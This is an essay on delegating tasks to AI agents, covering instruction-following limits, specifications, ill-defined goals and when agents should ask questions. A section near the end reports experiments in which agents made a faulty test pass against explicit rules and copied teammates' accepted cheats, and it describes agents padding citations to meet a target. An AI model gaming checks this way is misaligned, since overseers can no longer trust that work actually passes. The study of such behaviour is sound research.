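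Participants in the study said that common ground with a colleague begins with hiring and grows as the team forms. An agent has read far more literature reviews than any colleague, so it needs little explanation of what a review is. But it lacks local knowledge, such as the department's practice of never citing unpublished work, or readers' annoyance that the last review ran to 60 pages. A user can write these details down only if they think of them.

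Other knowledge is hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can put into words. Someone can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Similarly, an experienced researcher may sense after a page that a paper is thin but have no rule for thinness to give an agent. More time and more words supply missing common ground, but they help much less with tacit knowledge. A colleague picks it up by working alongside the researcher. For an agent, the nearest substitute is probably examples, such as three reviews the researcher admires and one they don't.

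Petridis and colleagues draw on research into crowd work, where employers faced this problem years before agents existed because they give written instructions to strangers. These employers often began with only a vague idea of what they needed, and found out what their instructions lacked when wrong work came back. Steven Dow and colleagues called this "understanding through failure" in 2011. They also warned that workers have to guess when instructions are sparse and are overwhelmed when they are dense. How the work was organised mattered as much as the wording of the instructions. In a scheme called Find-Fix-Verify, one group of workers marks the passages that need improvement, another rewrites them and a third votes on the rewrites, so nobody needs instructions for the whole job.

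The participants in the 2026 study heeded the warning about sparse instructions but assumed the warning about dense instructions didn't apply to AI.

### How many instructions a model can follow

Experiments contradict that assumption. If a model keeps each instruction with probability $q$, and failures are independent, its chance of keeping all $k$ is

$$P(\text{all kept}) = q^k$$

This is the same formula as for a run of $n$ steps, with instructions in place of steps. A model that follows each instruction 98% of the time follows all 40 instructions in 45% of its answers.

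*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included up to 500 given words, with each word counting as one instruction. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. That figure is out of date. The software company Arize reran the test in 2026 and reported a tenfold improvement within about a year (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*).

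Including a word is an easy instruction, though. In July 2026, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that kept between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs and a fixed closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The share of essays that kept every rule fell quickly:

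| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

The format of the rules (bullet points, plain text, prose or a table) made little difference, except that Gemini did much worse with prose and tables when there were 40 or more rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others.

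*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) used harder rules. A typical request was for an essay on renewable energy with no letter "e", exactly three paragraphs and no word longer than eight letters. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the models fell below half with three rules or fewer. The models followed even a single rule only 71% of the time on average, so seven is not a general limit. Each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure, which a model has to keep track of while writing, twice as much as it reduced compliance with rules about words.

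Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, as the formula assumes. When given eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. The formula gives less than 0.1% for $q = 0.41$, but the average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the successes. Planning before writing didn't help. Correcting a draft, or taking the best of five attempts, let models handle one or two more rules. An agent that can run a program to count paragraphs would presumably do better on rules of that kind, but counting can't check whether the tone is right.

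The independence also depends on the rules being compatible. Vasileva discarded combinations of rules that couldn't all hold at once, which at 12 rules meant rejecting about 98% of those drawn. Nobody does this for an ordinary specification. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that growing tension between instructions was an important reason why models followed fewer of them as the number rose to ten. The opportunities for conflict grow faster than the list, because $k$ instructions form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. Ten instructions make 45 and 40 make 780. A user who asks for a short review, full coverage and a worked example for every theme has created a conflict, even though each request is reasonable on its own.

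The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how often they apply. In *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), GPT-4o mini, a small older model, had to replace certain words in a meaningless text with others. It could follow about 37 replacement rules with 95% accuracy, but only about half as many when the rules applied as densely as possible.

All of these tests require only one answer, but over a long run models may stop following earlier instructions. Kutomanov's review of earlier work describes SEQUOR, a test in which models had to follow constraints throughout a 50-turn conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In an older test with up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22 percentage points. This supports restating the relevant requirements for each subtask,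 as LongHorizon-Harness does, though both tests used conversations without tools.

Instructions from real products are longer and messier than any of these. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. According to Kutomanov, the best model at the time fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, and models struggled most with tool descriptions and complex conditions. *AGENTIF* recommends splitting the task into parts with shorter instructions.

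Where a rule appears also affects how often agents follow it, which is a problem for users who give an agent thousands of files. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models the same workplace rule either in the user's message or in a document that the agent would come across. All 12 broke the rule more often when it was in the document. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, violations rose from 12.9% of tasks to 64.9% in the basic version of the test. For six models that broke the rule less often, the gap was at most about five percentage points. A user who cares about a rule should therefore put it in the request, even if it is already in the department's handbook.

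### What a user can leave out

If every added instruction weakens the others a little, the user has to choose which ones to include. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt omits. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt included ten of these requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all 20.

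In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as opening with a summary, and worst on requirements that apply only under some condition (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather. Of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts, 65.2% did not need stating because the models would have met them anyway.

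Stating all the requirements in one prompt also made models less likely to meet them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met requirements 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated only one. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time and Llama 79.7%. A search program that tried different selections of requirements improved average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The best prompt therefore left out some requirements, and the ones it stated were often different from those a developer would pick.

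However, leaving a requirement unstated means relying on the model's default behavior, which can change between versions. When a new version of a model came out, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. This matters much more for a prompt that serves customers for years than for a single literature review. The models tested are also old, and newer ones probably infer more unstated requirements. Still, the pattern suggests which instructions are worth including. An agent probably doesn't need to be told "Use headings", but it may need a conditional rule, the kind that models most often missed, such as "If a preprint has since appeared in a journal, cite the journal version."

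### Instruction files for coding agents

Many programmers give agents more written instructions by keeping a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in a project's folder, which the agent reads at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public projects have such a file. It typically describes how the code is organised, which tools to use and what conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether the files help. They built 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. These files averaged 641 words. They ran four coding agents on the tasks with the developers' file, with an AI-written file and with no file. They also tried AI-written files on 300 tasks from better-known projects. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the AI-written ones lowered it by 0.5% to 2%, but none of these differences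 was statistically significant. AI-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned the tool uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the added cost. Project overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent could not learn from the project itself, such as an unusual convention.

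*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would have missed a difference of 30 percentage points almost half the time, so the tasks that agents nearly solved are more informative than the averages. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after the login had failed. This was a poor design choice that information about the project would not have prevented.

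One file saved time by warning that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner, although this result rests on five tasks. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, also found savings in time and output, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found extra cost. Both results may be right, because a file can save money by steering an agent away from slow work but will add cost if it asks for extra checks.

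These experiments provide less evidence about large specifications than they seem to. Each task already came with a description of what the code should do, which Gloaguen and colleagues had rewritten to make it precise, and success meant passing tests. When developers asked for uv, the agents used it, as the developers wanted, but the tests did not measure this.

### Long specifications and short ones

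The case for detail is strongest in spec-driven development, in which developers write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists 40 practices for doing this well. It argues that agents fill gaps with their own assumptions and return code that looks like an answer, and that the specification is the one thing people can review before the code exists. One practitioner's team writes "must" in its specifications because an agent may treat "should" as optional. An opinion piece published by O'Reilly adds that slow human work used to expose vague requirements, because a colleague would eventually come back with a question. A fast agent can turn the same vague idea into a plausible system before anyone has agreed on what the system is for.

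A detailed specification can also save money. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cutting the specification to a bare statement of what the user wanted raised the cost of five coding tasks by about 30% but barely changed the success rate. The cost increase ranged from 13% to 115% across tasks.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues for brevity and presents a 926-word specification for a complete coding agent. It recommends a limit of 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading, so that a person can check the whole document in one sitting. It also advises describing what the program should do and leaving out how, because a sentence that names a particular library will go out of date. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 21 practitioners and on 266 software projects, found that implementation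 details may help the agent now but make the specification go out of date as the code changes. The O'Reilly piece warns that a project with a stale specification has two specifications, and that agents will often try to obey both.

Length alone is a poor guide to a specification's quality. *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) compared specifications that different agents wrote for moving software to a new system. One of about 1,597 lines did not give consistently better results than one of about 193. Gemini's results changed substantially when it rewrote the long specification in its own preferred form, but the same step did not generally improve the results of Copilot, another coding agent.

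The two camps are closer than the word counts suggest. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* calls for a specification that covers every behaviour and error condition, worded so unambiguously that two independent implementations would behave alike. Its example is short because it leaves out methods. Leaving them out works for software, where the user rarely cares how the program gets its answer. It works less well for the literature review, because readers judge a review partly by its method, so the collections searched and the reasons for excluding papers are part of the result.

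The O'Reilly piece recommends matching the amount of detail to the kind of work. Converting data from one format to another calls for a detailed specification, since tests can enforce every line. For exploratory work such as research synthesis, the piece recommends specifying boundaries: what must be true, what must not happen, what evidence the result needs and which decisions remain with a person. No experiment here tests that advice on open-ended work, but it fits what a user can know at the start of the review. They can require the agent to open every paper it cites, forbid unpublished sources and reserve the choice of themes for themselves. These rules take a few lines, and the user can write them before knowing what the themes will be.

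## Goals that are not fully known at the start

Users can keep the choice of themes for themselves only if they realise that they haven't made it yet. Many gaps in a specification are harder to notice. Besides what the user left out (underspecification) and what the user has yet to settle (an undetermined goal), there are facts that nobody involved knows until the work brings them to light. The literature review has gaps of all three kinds:

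| What is missing | Who has the answer at the start | Example from the literature review | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unstated requirement | The user | The agent should work out themes before it writes an outline | A fuller specification, or a question |
| An undiscovered fact | Nobody involved | The agent can't open the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing papers | Doing some of the work |
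| An undecided preference | Nobody at all | Whether the whole review should be about catching bad work | Seeing results, then choosing |

The first two examples come from a small trial run that Petridis and colleagues imagine for their research assistant. One gap can also lead to another. If an agent can't open the library, it may use free collections instead. These contain many preprints, so the user's view of preprints then matters a great deal.

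### Why better writing fills only one of these gaps

A specification can only include requirements its writer knows. A user who knows a requirement can state it in a sentence, and the difficulty is thinking to do so. When Pu and colleagues deleted details from complete instructions, some of the results still looked complete. For example, without its age limits, a request to find all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request to find all users, which an agent can finish without noticing that anything is missing. The researchers removed such cases from their test. A real user would probably spot the mistake in the result and could fix it with three or four words.

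The user can only plan ahead for undiscovered facts, for example by writing "If you can't open the library, look for copies on the authors' own pages." This works for the surprises that the user foresees. But ten independent yes-or-no facts can combine in $2^{10}$, or 1,024, ways, and the user doesn't know beforehand which combinations need their own instruction. A general principle, such as preferring published versions, covers more cases but leaves more for the agent to interpret.

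A more careful specification can do harm when the user hasn't decided what they want. Suppose a template for a literature search has a box for preprints, and the user writes "exclude" only because the box needs an answer. The agent obeys, and four hours later the user learns that most of the relevant work was in preprints. The agent had no way to know that the user hadn't thought the rule through. "I haven't decided about preprints" would have been a better entry, although it would still leave the question open.

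### Simon's architect

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, studied such problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which lists six features of a well-structured problem. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent the possible moves. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it might gain along the way. Fifth, if the problem involves the outside world, the solver can predict exactly what each action will do. Sixth, all this takes a feasible amount of computing and searching.

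Designing a house meets almost none of Simon's criteria for a well-structured problem, unless the architect uses a standard plan. The client states a few needs and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2. Even after a long conversation, the goals are quite incomplete. Nobody could list in advance every structure and material that the architect might consider.

Simon argues that architects still manage because they never face the whole problem at once. When they start designing a house, they think of things to settle early, such as the plot, the style and the number of storeys. When they turn to the heating, they think of the lowest outdoor temperature to expect and the choice of fuels. At any moment they are working on a fairly well-structured piece, while the overall problem keeps changing as new requirements surface. Simon calls such a problem well structured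 in the small and ill structured in the large.

An architect who works out the requirements while designing can undo an earlier decision after forgetting the reasons for it, and can miss some suitable requirements. The order of work also affects the result, so an architect who starts with the façade will design a different house from one who starts with the floor plan. AI agents have the same difficulties. For example, an agent that outlines a literature review before reading much will probably produce a different review from one that reads first, even with the same instructions and papers.

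Simon concluded that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanisms to solve ill-structured problems. The success of language models doesn't settle whether he was right, because they work so differently from the programs he knew. But his description of how such problems are solved fits today's agents, which work on one small piece at a time and draw on a huge store of knowledge and on what they learn from their actions.

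Simon's account fits the client's wishes less well. In it, missing requirements come from the architect's memory, from reference books and specialists, or from the world itself. These sources can supply undiscovered facts and much of what an expert would consider obvious, but not a preference that the client hasn't formed. Simon's architects use their own taste instead, and he notes that the more distinguished they are, the less they expect the client to provide the constraints. People who hire a famous architect usually want this, but a researcher who asks an agent for a review may not want the agent's taste in themes, and has rarely said whether they do.

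### Wicked problems

In the same year, two professors at Berkeley, one of design and one of city planning, took a much darker view. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called the problems of public policy "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation. They gave wicked problems ten properties. They had motorways, schools and street crime in mind, and only some of the properties hold for work that one person hands to an agent:

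| Property of a wicked problem | Does it hold for the literature review? |
|---|---|
| It has no definitive formulation | Yes. What the agent needs to know depends on what the review will argue |
| It has no stopping rule | Yes. Another search might always find another useful paper |
| Solutions are good or bad, not true or false | Mostly. Somebody can check the citations, but has to judge the themes |
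| No test of a solution is immediate or final | Partly. The user can judge a good deal on first reading |
| Every attempt counts | Mostly no. The user can throw a version away |
| Nobody can list all the possible solutions | Yes |
| Each problem is essentially unique | Partly. Reviews share methods, though not themes |
| Each problem is a symptom of another | Sometimes. The user may want a review because a project is stuck |
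| The chosen explanation determines the solution | Yes. Blaming poor work on careless workers and blaming it on unclear instructions lead to different reviews |
| The planner has no right to be wrong | Yes for the user, who answers for the review |

The lack of a definitive formulation matters most for delegation. Rittel and Webber argue that people can't understand a wicked problem before they start solving it, because the information they need depends on the solution they have in mind. People working on poverty have to study schools if they trace it to poor schooling, but clinics if they trace it to ill health. Rittel and Webber therefore rejected the textbook sequence of understanding the problem, gathering information and then working out a solution. A long specification written before any work begins follows much the same sequence. It suits the payroll migration but is a poor fit for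 a review whose argument will come out of the reading.

Rittel and Webber write that a planner stops for reasons outside the problem, when time, money or patience runs out. An agent doesn't run out of patience, so somebody has to choose a limit for it. If the task is a literature review, reaching a limit of 60 papers or four hours doesn't show whether the review is good.

The claim that every attempt counts is the one that applies least well to an agent's drafts. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then residents have moved and the money has been spent. A bad outline uses some computing and an hour of the user's attention, so drafts can help a user discover a goal. Actions outside the document are the exception. If the agent emails forty researchers to ask for their unpublished data, it can't take the emails back.

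Rittel and Webber also thought planning was hard because a diverse public has no common standard for judging the result. One user working alone doesn't have this problem, but a committee that commissions a review may well have it. The committee's goal could be unsettled even if each member knows exactly what they want.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Psychologists have collected much evidence that people asked what they want often have no preference to report yet. *The Construction of Preference* (Paul Slovic, 1995) sums up this work and argues that people frequently build a preference when they have to choose, based on whatever stands out in the situation. In experiments Slovic had run with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. They focused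 on the odds when choosing and on the amounts of money when setting a price.

People's choices also depend on which options they are shown. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and they split evenly. When other people could also choose a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the middle one and 22% the cheapest. The third camera changed how people chose between the two cheaper ones, though most people didn't choose it.

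An agent that offers a user three outlines therefore has some influence over the goal, because the choice of options affects which one the user prefers. If one outline is enormous, the middle one will look moderate. The user's choice still has value, since they may be happy with the review that follows.

Simonson himself later argued that the field had gone too far. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he proposed that people also have stable dispositions that they discover only through experience. For example, someone may have no opinion about a pillow in the shop but a strong one after sleeping on it. Both accounts probably apply to the literature review. A user may have been bound to find a chapter on payment schemes dull, and may have no lasting preference between five themes and six. Asking at the start would not have produced a reliable answer in either case.

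Employers on crowd-work sites often learned what they wanted by seeing failed attempts. Petridis and colleagues trace this "understanding through failure" to *Shepherding the Crowd* (Dow, Bunge and colleagues, 2011). In *Sprout* (2018), Bragg, Mausam and Weld give three reasons for poor crowd work. The instructions may be unclear, the workers may lack practice, or the employers may not understand the finer points of their own task until they see attempts at it.

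Their tool, Sprout, speeds up this learning. Workers first try a small sample of the task, such as marking which pictures show birds. The program picks out pictures on which they disagree, and other workers say whether the instructions are ambiguous and suggest a rule. One suggested rule concerned toy birds. Sprout keeps the category "toy bird" for the employer to consider but discards the workers' votes on whether toys should count, because only the employer can decide that. The failed attempt revealed a question that the employer might never have asked.

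Feedback is simpler when the standard already exists. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues had workers write reviews of six products they owned. Some got no feedback, some assessed their own reviews with a checklist, and some got an expert's assessment based on the same checklist. Both forms of assessment improved the reviews, and quality did not differ overall between them. The researchers had a checklist because they already knew what made a product review useful. The user of the research assistant has no such list for the themes, and early attempts are partly meant to produce one.

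The lesson about failed attempts also applies to agents, but a failure can waste more work. An employer who gives crowd workers thousands of small items can learn from the first twenty and correct the rest. Because a literature review is one long item, the person who assigned it will by default see the first failure only when the text is finished.

### Contracts with gaps

People often delegate work before settling every detail, and economists have a theory of how they do it. A contract can't cover every case, because the parties can't foresee everything, writing clauses costs money, and courts can't verify some things that matter. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, applied this theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They compared a designer who specifies a reward for an AI system with an employer who writes a contract.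 Both leave things out and may get what they wrote down instead of what they wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. The designer has not thought about a vase in the way, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. Law, custom and shared ideas of decent behaviour supply terms that contracts between people leave unwritten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that AI systems would need some comparable way to fill the gaps from the norms of the community they work in.

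The robot in the example knew only its reward, but a capable agent of 2026 has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and reads instructions in ordinary language, so it would very likely avoid the vase without being told to. Yang and colleagues support this with their finding that models often meet requirements missing from the prompt. Pu and colleagues found less gap-filling when they made 233 incomplete versions of office tasks by removing details that looked important and hard to guess. Agents always worked out what was missing in 15 versions, succeeded sometimes but not always in 54, and failed every time in 146. The other 18 had turned into different tasks.

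The reply works best for norms that are widely known. A model can learn from its training that a review should describe how the author searched for papers. But if one department never cites unpublished work and hasn't published that rule, the model can't learn it from training. Knowing a norm also doesn't guarantee following it. People follow norms partly because colleagues notice and remember breaches.

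Norms also leave many choices open. Academic custom rules out invented citations and hidden conflicts of interest, but it allows either a review of how orchestration works or a review of how supervisors catch bad work. The useful norm for undecided preferences is that a decent contractor who finds a major choice left open doesn't make it without telling the client, though exactly when to ask is a separate question.

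### When a measure stands in for the goal

A user who can't say what makes a literature review good may instead ask for something countable, such as at least 60 papers, half of them from the past three years, under five themes. The agent can also invent substitute criteria itself. For example, the manager in LongHorizon-Harness has to write acceptance criteria for every subtask, so it must make some up if the goal is unsettled.

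A stand-in for the real goal is sometimes unavoidable, as Simon's chess example shows. A chess program can't calculate which move is best, so it scores positions by an approximate formula and picks the move with the highest score. It can pick the highest-scoring move every time and still lose. Rittel and Webber say that constructing the measure is the wicked part of a problem, and probably matters more than the search for the best solution that follows. One suggestion in their discussion of street crime is to repeal the laws that define certain crimes, which would lower the crime figures without making anybody safer.

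Part of the trouble is plain statistics. Suppose an agent writes many outlines and scores each one, and the score $S$ is the true quality $Q$ plus an unrelated error $E$, all measured from their averages. If $Q$ and $E$ follow normal distributions with variances $\sigma_Q^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the expected quality of an outline with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s$$

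When the outlines' quality and the error in their scores vary equally, half of the winning outline's lead is luck. Choosing the outline with the highest score still helps, because the other half of the lead comes from better quality.

A measurable target can stop helping when the agent can raise its score directly. If a literature review is meant to cover about 60 papers and five themes, the agent can cite papers it knows only from their abstracts or split one theme in two. Each step raises the score and makes the review slightly worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the same effect among employees in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If pay depends on the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers shift effort away from the rest, so a teacher paid by test scores may neglect curiosity and clear writing. They showed that a fixed wage can then work better than a bonus.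 The equivalent for an agent would be to treat "about 60 papers" as a rough guide to size and not as a condition for accepting the review.

An agent that pads a bibliography to reach the 60 papers a user asked for may have broken no rule. Reward hacking is more serious: the agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, often against explicit instructions.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

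*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether agents pick up reward hacking from one another. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions before each experiment. GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, did most of the agents' work.

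Each agent got a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were not allowed to change the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and an agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input.

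Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was empty. A further experiment traced most of this cheating to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

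Seeing a successful cheat had a larger effect. Among agents whose record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat did not always prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. This may be because the record also showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass.

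The habit of cheating carried over to new work within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so a new session removed most of the difference.

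Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, that share reached only 12%. In smaller teams, the timing of a warning mattered a great deal. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, and 82% copied one recorded as accepted.

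These results show how strongly a flawed measure can push agents to break a rule they have just read, but the cheating wasn't universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The setting also differs from ordinary delegation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test that honest work could never pass. The agents also knew the goal, which was to write correct code and leave the tests alone, so the experiments provide little evidence about what agents do when the user hasn't settled the goal.

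The finding about the acceptance sentence is the closest to everyday use, because it needed no team and no planted cheat. Users write similar sentences when they tell an agent that a literature review will pass if it has 60 citations. Nobody has tested whether this leads to padding or invented sources. One everyday counterpart to the shared record is a folder of past reviews that the department accepted. If some of those reviews cite papers that the review writers never opened, an agent that uses them as models could learn to get a review accepted by doing the same.

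## When the agent should ask and when it should guess

Like a good contractor, an agent should ask about major choices and settle minor ones itself. Each question interrupts the user and each guess puts later work at risk, so the agent has to weigh asking against guessing many times in a long run.

The agent should ask when an answer would prevent a larger loss than the interruption causes:

$$pL - R > c$$

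Here $p$ is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ is the loss from a wrong guess, $R$ is the expected loss that would remain after an answer, and $c$ is the loss from interrupting the user. $R$ is rarely zero, because the user may answer a slightly different question, the agent may misread the answer, or the answer may come too late to save finished work.

### The same question, early and late

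Suppose an agent is about to start the literature review and doesn't know whether the user accepts preprints. Interrupting the user to ask would take 10 minutes of their time. A wrong guess would lose them 120 minutes: 20 to read a review based on the wrong papers and 100 to explain the problem and wait for a new version. The agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, so the expected loss from guessing is 36 minutes. If it asks, it still has a 5% chance of getting the rule wrong, so the expected loss falls to 6 minutes. The agent should ask, because the 30 minutes saved outweigh the 10-minute interruption.

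Now suppose the agent guessed and has written nine-tenths of the review. The chance of a wrong guess is still 30%, but asking now would save only the 20 minutes of reading, because a wrong review would have to be rewritten anyway. The expected saving is 6 minutes, which is less than the time lost to an interruption. The agent should finish the review and state its assumption at the top.

Late questions can still be worth asking if something important depends on the answer. If the agent is about to email the finished review to the whole department, there may be a 10% chance that the user wanted to read it first. If a premature email would lead to 300 minutes of apologies and corrections, the expected loss is 30 minutes, and asking first would prevent nearly all of it.

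Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general version of this rule. The agent has a belief $b$, a set of probabilities for what the user might want, and $V(b)$ is the expected value of the best action under that belief. The value of a question $q$ is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $y$ is a possible answer and $b_y$ is the agent's belief after hearing it. The agent picks the question with the highest value and asks it if that value exceeds $c$.

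A simpler policy, asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues had models identify an animal for 1 point or a patient's disease for 10. A model that is 80% sure has an expected loss of 0.2 points in the first case and 2 in the second. If each question deducts half a point, the model should ask only about the disease. Across these and two other kinds of task, the value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. The tasks were short, and the models (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are old.

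The rule only helps an agent that notices it is guessing. If an agent takes "recent papers" to mean the past five years and never considers another reading, it will set $p$ to zero and won't ask, however serious a mistake would be.

### Removing information from working tasks

LHAW tests whether agents notice such gaps. Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces data and tests for AI models, began with tasks that agents could already do at least in part. The tasks came from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, in which agents use various online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real programs.

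A language model first marked the pieces of each instruction that could be removed and sorted them into four types. Goals say what to produce, constraints set rules and thresholds, inputs identify the data to use, and context supplies background knowledge. The model also rated how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one, each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A piece's priority was

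$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

The name of an output file scores high because the agent can't guess it, while the name of an input file scores lower because the agent can look for it in the folder.

The model then deleted one or two pieces and edited the rest to read smoothly. In one payroll task, the full instruction was to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version kept the names of both files and of the new spreadsheet's columns but left out the calculation.

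Finally, agents attempted each shortened task several times without being able to ask questions. Pu and colleagues called a variant outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if at least one attempt succeeded but the results differed, and benign if every attempt reached the same successful result. Of the 285 published variants, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so it doesn't show how often missing information is critical in practice.

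To test asking, they gave agents a tool for sending questions to a simulated user, another language model that had the full instruction, the shortened one and a list of what was missing. It answered questions about the missing pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment or said it wasn't sure. The agents' instructions warned them that the task might lack critical information, a warning real users would seldom think to add.

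The table shows how often four models completed MCP-Atlas tasks in at least one of three attempts, a measure called pass@3:

| Model | Full instructions | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

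Most of the recovery came from the outcome-critical variants, where Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On the 20 benign variants, GPT-5.2 completed 19 without questions and 17 with them. That difference could be chance, but the result shows that questions add little when the agent can work out the answer.

No model regained its full score on MCP-Atlas, although the simulated user would have supplied all the missing information if asked. Poor questions may be part of the reason. A language model reviewed the attempts in which the agent asked questions and found that the agent had asked about the wrong thing or missed something critical in 41% of them, and in 58% of those that failed.

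### Asking often and asking rarely

GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on MCP-Atlas, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in more attempts and asked more of them in each. A real user would have had to spend time answering the extra questions, which pass@3 doesn't measure.

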